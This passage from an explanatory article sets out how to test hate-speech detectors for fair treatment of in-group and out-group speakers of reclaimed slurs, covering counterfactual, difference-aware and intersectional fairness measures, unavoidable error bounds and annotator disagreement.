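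Borkan and colleagues designed the measures for identities mentioned in comments, and labelled 450,000 comments with those identities. But a tester can also define the groups by speaker. In the invented example, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, with half credit for ties, gives a subgroup AUC of 0.64 for insiders and 0.66 for outsiders, so by this measure the detector seems to treat the groups about equally. But the BPSN AUC for insiders is only 0.55, close to chance, because most of the insiders' harmless texts match the outsiders' harmful ones word for word, and a speaker-blind detector has to give matching texts the same score.

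### Counterfactual fairness

Group measures compare averages over many texts. Counterfactual fairness compares each text with an altered copy. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call a classifier f fair if, for every text x and every altered copy x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small permitted difference. They made the copies by swapping identity words. One toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

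This test concerns people mentioned in the text. To test whether a detector treats speakers differently, a researcher would keep the text and change only its stated author. Any speaker-blind detector would pass because it never receives the author's identity. The detector in the example would get a perfect score, even though its false positive rate for insiders is 65%.

Garg and colleagues recognised that swapping one identity for another in a comment sometimes changes the right answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so they call the pair an asymmetric counterfactual. Because they expected most such pairs to start from a toxic comment, they focused on harmless comments, where the swap should seldom change the answer.

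That shortcut fails for speakers if the tester starts with insiders' posts. Of the 84 texts in the example that are harmless from an insider, 66 are harmful from an outsider. It works in the other direction, since all 18 texts that are harmless from an outsider are also harmless from an insider. A tester who has only one label per text could start with harmless posts by outsiders and check that the detector gives the same answer when the stated author is an insider. This would reveal prejudice against insiders, but it wouldn't show whether the detector understands reclaimed slurs.

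Changing the words of a post to name a different group can also produce odd wording, and a detector may respond to that rather than to the new group. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) turned 2,649 Dutch posts into as many as 49,104 altered ones, depending on the method. One method changed "speak Dutch" to the equivalent of "speak Latina", and another broke Dutch rules for adjectives. Changing a stated author leaves the post intact, though some authors will be implausible.

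Improving counterfactual fairness can make group gaps worse. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured both in models including BERT (2018) and Qwen3-4B (2025). When they trained BERT on comments with the racial terms swapped, the average change in its score after a swap fell from 3.2 points to 0.5. But the gap in false positive rates between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.5 points to 5.9, and the gap in false negative rates from 10 to 18. No debiasing method they tried improved every measure.

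Their test doesn't separate speakers from targets, because an identity word in a comment may describe either. They also left out comments with slurs, arguing that a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity. But that is what a test needs to determine for reclaimed slurs.

### Errors that a speaker-blind detector cannot avoid

Sixty-six of the texts are harmful only when they come from an outsider. A detector that doesn't know who is speaking is wrong about the insider if it flags one of these texts and wrong about the outsider if it doesn't. It therefore gets at least 66 of the 200 pairs wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 67%.

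The detector in the example makes 84 errors. A better model of the text could remove at most 18 of them. These come from the one harmful text it missed and the eight harmless texts it flagged, each counted once for each of the two speakers. The other 66 would remain however much text the detector trained on.

This calculation gives insiders and outsiders equal weight, but real platforms rarely have equal numbers of each. Let p be the share of posts with a given text that insiders write. For the 66 texts, flagging is wrong for a share p of the posts and leaving them up is wrong for 1 − p. If p is the same for every text, the fewest errors possible per 100 posts is

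66 × min(p, 1 − p)

The best policy is to flag these texts when p is below one half and leave them up when it is above. The table assumes the detector is right about the other 34 texts.

| Posts by insiders | Policy with fewest errors | Errors per 100 posts | False positive rate, insiders | False negative rate, outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Flag the 66 texts | 13 | 79% | 0% |
| 50% | Either | 33 | 79% or 0% | 0% or 80% |
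| 80% | Leave them up | 13 | 0% | 80% |

In the first row, the detector is 87% accurate overall but flags 79% of insiders' harmless texts. If insiders are a minority on a platform, a developer who maximises accuracy will therefore make every unavoidable error fall on insiders.

The cutoff also depends on how bad each error is. If a wrongful removal is c times as bad as a missed harmful post, flagging is better only when p is below 1/(1 + c). If a wrongful removal is twice as bad, the cutoff falls from one half to one third. Since p is likely to be much higher in a forum for queer users than across the whole platform, the platform could prevent some errors by setting a policy for each forum, without guessing anyone's identity.

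A similar bound applies to scores between 0 and 1. If a share a of annotators would report a post by an insider and a share b would report it from an outsider, then for any single score s,

|s − a| + |s − b| ≥ |a − b|

For the n-word posts in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, annotators' reporting rates differed by about 0.30 between the two speakers. Perspective's average distances from the two sets of judgements add up to 0.56, and any tool that reads only the text would have a total of at least 0.30. For the f-word, the minimum is 0.28 and Perspective's total is 0.61. For the b-word, they are 0.16 and 0.40. Perspective could have done better on all three slurs without information about the speaker, but it could not have matched both sets of judgements.

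### When the output should change

To be right about both speakers, a detector's two outputs must match the two labels. The difference between the outputs must therefore equal the difference between the labels:

f(x, in-group) − f(x, out-group) = y(in-group) − y(out-group)

A test should require the same output where the labels agree across speakers and a different output where they differ. It must also check that each output is correct, because a detector that flagged all 18 harmless texts from both speakers would be consistent but wrong.

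Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, provide two measures that suit this rule, though they wrote them for language models answering multiple-choice questions about social groups. Applied to speakers, they are

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

Among the texts whose labels differ between speakers, A counts those on which the detector makes the right distinction, B those on which it makes the reverse distinction, and C those on which it makes none. Among the texts whose labels agree, D counts those on which the detector is harsher to one speaker, and E those on which it is harsher to the other. DiffAware resembles recall, and CtxtAware resembles precision.

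Suppose a detector is given the speaker's identity. On the 66 texts where the right label depends on the speaker, it makes the right distinction on 44, the reverse on 2 and none on 20. It also makes a needless distinction on 11 of the other 34. Its DiffAware is 44/66, or 67%, and its CtxtAware is 44/55, or 80%. A detector that isn't given the speaker's identity has a DiffAware of zero. Testers should report reversals separately because CtxtAware leaves them out, and a detector that is harsher towards insiders than outsiders is worse than one that ignores the speaker.

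Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 favour models that treat all groups alike. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o (both 2024) scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Prompting models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their DiffAware scores. Prompting them to make distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so the models made more distinctions without getting better at choosing when to make them.

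The more recent *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the order of the questions matters. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6 (both 2026), on four of those benchmarks. They first asked whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, and only then asked for a decision. This gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They take this as evidence that models recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as an easier rule.

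DiffAware alone can't establish that, because a model can raise its score by making distinctions everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting the model's answer to the first question didn't always improve its decision. Still, the method would be easy to adapt to moderation, where a prompt could ask whether the author's group changes what a post means before asking whether to flag it. The benchmarks don't cover reclaimed slurs, so whether this would help is untested.

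A good test also needs some stated identities that shouldn't change the label. If a detector stops flagging a slur against gay men when the author is described as a gay man, but also when the author is described as a dentist, it may be responding to any description of the author.

### Intersectional groups

A detector can look fair when each identity is tested separately and still be unfair to people with a particular combination of identities. For example, given equal numbers of harmless posts from four groups, a detector could have false positive rates of 20% for Black men, 5% for Black women, 5% for white men and 20% for white women. The average would be 12.5% for Black speakers, white speakers, men and women, so a test that compared races and sexes separately would find no gap.

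*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) describes several measures for such groups, and these measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. The earlier discussion of causes used invented false positive rates of 5% for speakers who are neither lesbian nor Muslim, 10% for other Muslims, 12% for other lesbians and 30% for lesbian Muslims. If these groups write 91%, 4%, 4% and 1% of harmless posts, respectively, the overall rate is 5.7%.

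- Subgroup fairness multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. For lesbian Muslims this is 24.3 × 0.01, or about 0.24 points. For all Muslims it is 0.41 points, so the worst-treated group looks like the smaller problem.
- Differential fairness uses the ratio between any two groups' rates, which must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. Here the largest ratio is 6, so ε is at least 1.8. Equal rates would give 0.
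- Max-min fairness divides the lowest rate by the highest, giving 5/30, or 0.17. Equal rates would give 1.

Gohar and Cheng warn that the weighting in subgroup fairness may leave small groups unprotected. The other two measures ignore group size, but noise affects them more. Suppose a detector has a true false positive rate of 10% for each of 16 groups, and the test contains 20 harmless posts from each group. There is an 87% chance that at least one group will have no false positives, which would make the max-min ratio zero even though the detector treats every group equally. There is also a 90% chance that at least one group will have a measured rate of 20% or more.

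Testers therefore need confidence intervals, and enough posts to keep those intervals narrow. Estimating a rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 harmless posts from each group. If a group writes 1% of posts, a random sample would need about 14,000 harmless posts to include 140 from that group. Stating the speaker's identity requires fewer posts, because the tester can attach all four identities to the same 140 texts, but annotators must then judge each text once for each identity.

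Even the 21-point gap in the example is uncertain. If the 100 texts are a random sample of such texts, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 1 to 41 points. The interval is wide mainly because only 18 of the texts are harmless when an outsider says them.

Repeated wording makes results look more certain than they are. Wang, Phan and colleagues had 2,000 questions in each benchmark but sometimes fewer than 100 distinct scenarios, so they used a cluster bootstrap. They repeatedly drew whole scenarios at random, with replacement, recalculated the score each time and took the range that contained 95% of the results. A tester using QueerReclaimLex should likewise draw from its 109 templates rather than treat every filled-in sentence as independent. In Huang and colleagues' Polish data, 86 people wrote all 10,919 tweets, so a gap between men and women might reflect the habits of a few prolific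 users.

Slurs raise another intersectional problem, because an author can be an insider for one word and an outsider for another. Of the 300 posts in *IYKYK*, 25 contained more than one of its three slurs, and one person who annotated the b-word was uncomfortable judging posts that also named groups they didn't belong to. A post containing both the n-word and the f-word needs to be tested with four stated speakers: a Black gay man, a Black straight man, a white gay man and a white straight man. The Black straight man and the white gay man would each be an insider for only one of the slurs.

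*IYKYK* recorded one in-group and one out-group judgement for each post, which can't show how annotators would treat either man.

Language models also add variation because they may answer differently when asked the same question again. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the models it evaluated was consistently both fair and reliable across intersectional settings, and that outcomes could be uneven even where the measured disparity was low. *When to Invoke* (2026) criticizes evaluations for often reporting average bias without its variance across groups. An average gap of 4 points could mean 4 points for each of ten groups, or 40 for one group and none for the rest.

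### Labels that people dispute

The example assumes that each text has a correct label for each speaker, but members of a community may disagree about a post. If a share q of them would report it, a detector that answers yes or no can agree with a randomly chosen member at most max(q, 1 − q) of the time. When 70% would report it, the best possible detector agrees with 70% of members.

Researchers can estimate this limit from how often annotators agree with one another. Two random members agree on a post with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 58% when q is 70%. If their average agreement over many posts is R, then

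highest possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

For posts by in-group authors in *IYKYK*, R was about 61% to 70%, depending on the slur, so no detector could match individual annotators on more than about 73% to 82% of them. For n-word posts by outsiders, agreement was so low that the limit is close to 50%. These are rough figures from six or nine annotators, but they show why 72% accuracy might be nearly as good as possible on one slur and mediocre on another.

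Because annotators disagree, a sensible test would apply the rule for when outputs should change only to texts on which most annotators agree for both speakers. For the other texts, it would compare the detector's score with the share of annotators who objected. The tester should report how many texts are in each group, because dropping the disputed ones makes any detector look better.

A small panel can't sort the texts reliably. If 60% of a community objects to a post, there is a 23% chance that at least five of six annotators will object, which would make the post look like a clear case. Unanswered questions can also skew a test. In *IYKYK*, annotators left about 12% of the required answers blank for the b-word but under 1% for the n-word, so a test that drops blanks leaves out more of the difficult b-word posts.

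### What researchers report

Many evaluations of hate-speech detectors contain no complete fairness analysis. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 44.6% reported computing costs. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness.

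Recent work covers more groups and systems. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) audited four commercial moderation classifiers for differences by gender, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation and ideology. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) calls for routine audits that report error rates by demographic group and disclose gaps between language communities.

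However, "error rates by demographic group" could refer to the groups that posts mention. A study could satisfy that request, and count among the 35.7%, without testing whether a detector treats speakers fairly. To make clear which they measured, researchers would need to say whose identity defines each group, how they know it, and which speaker the annotators had in mind when they labelled the posts.
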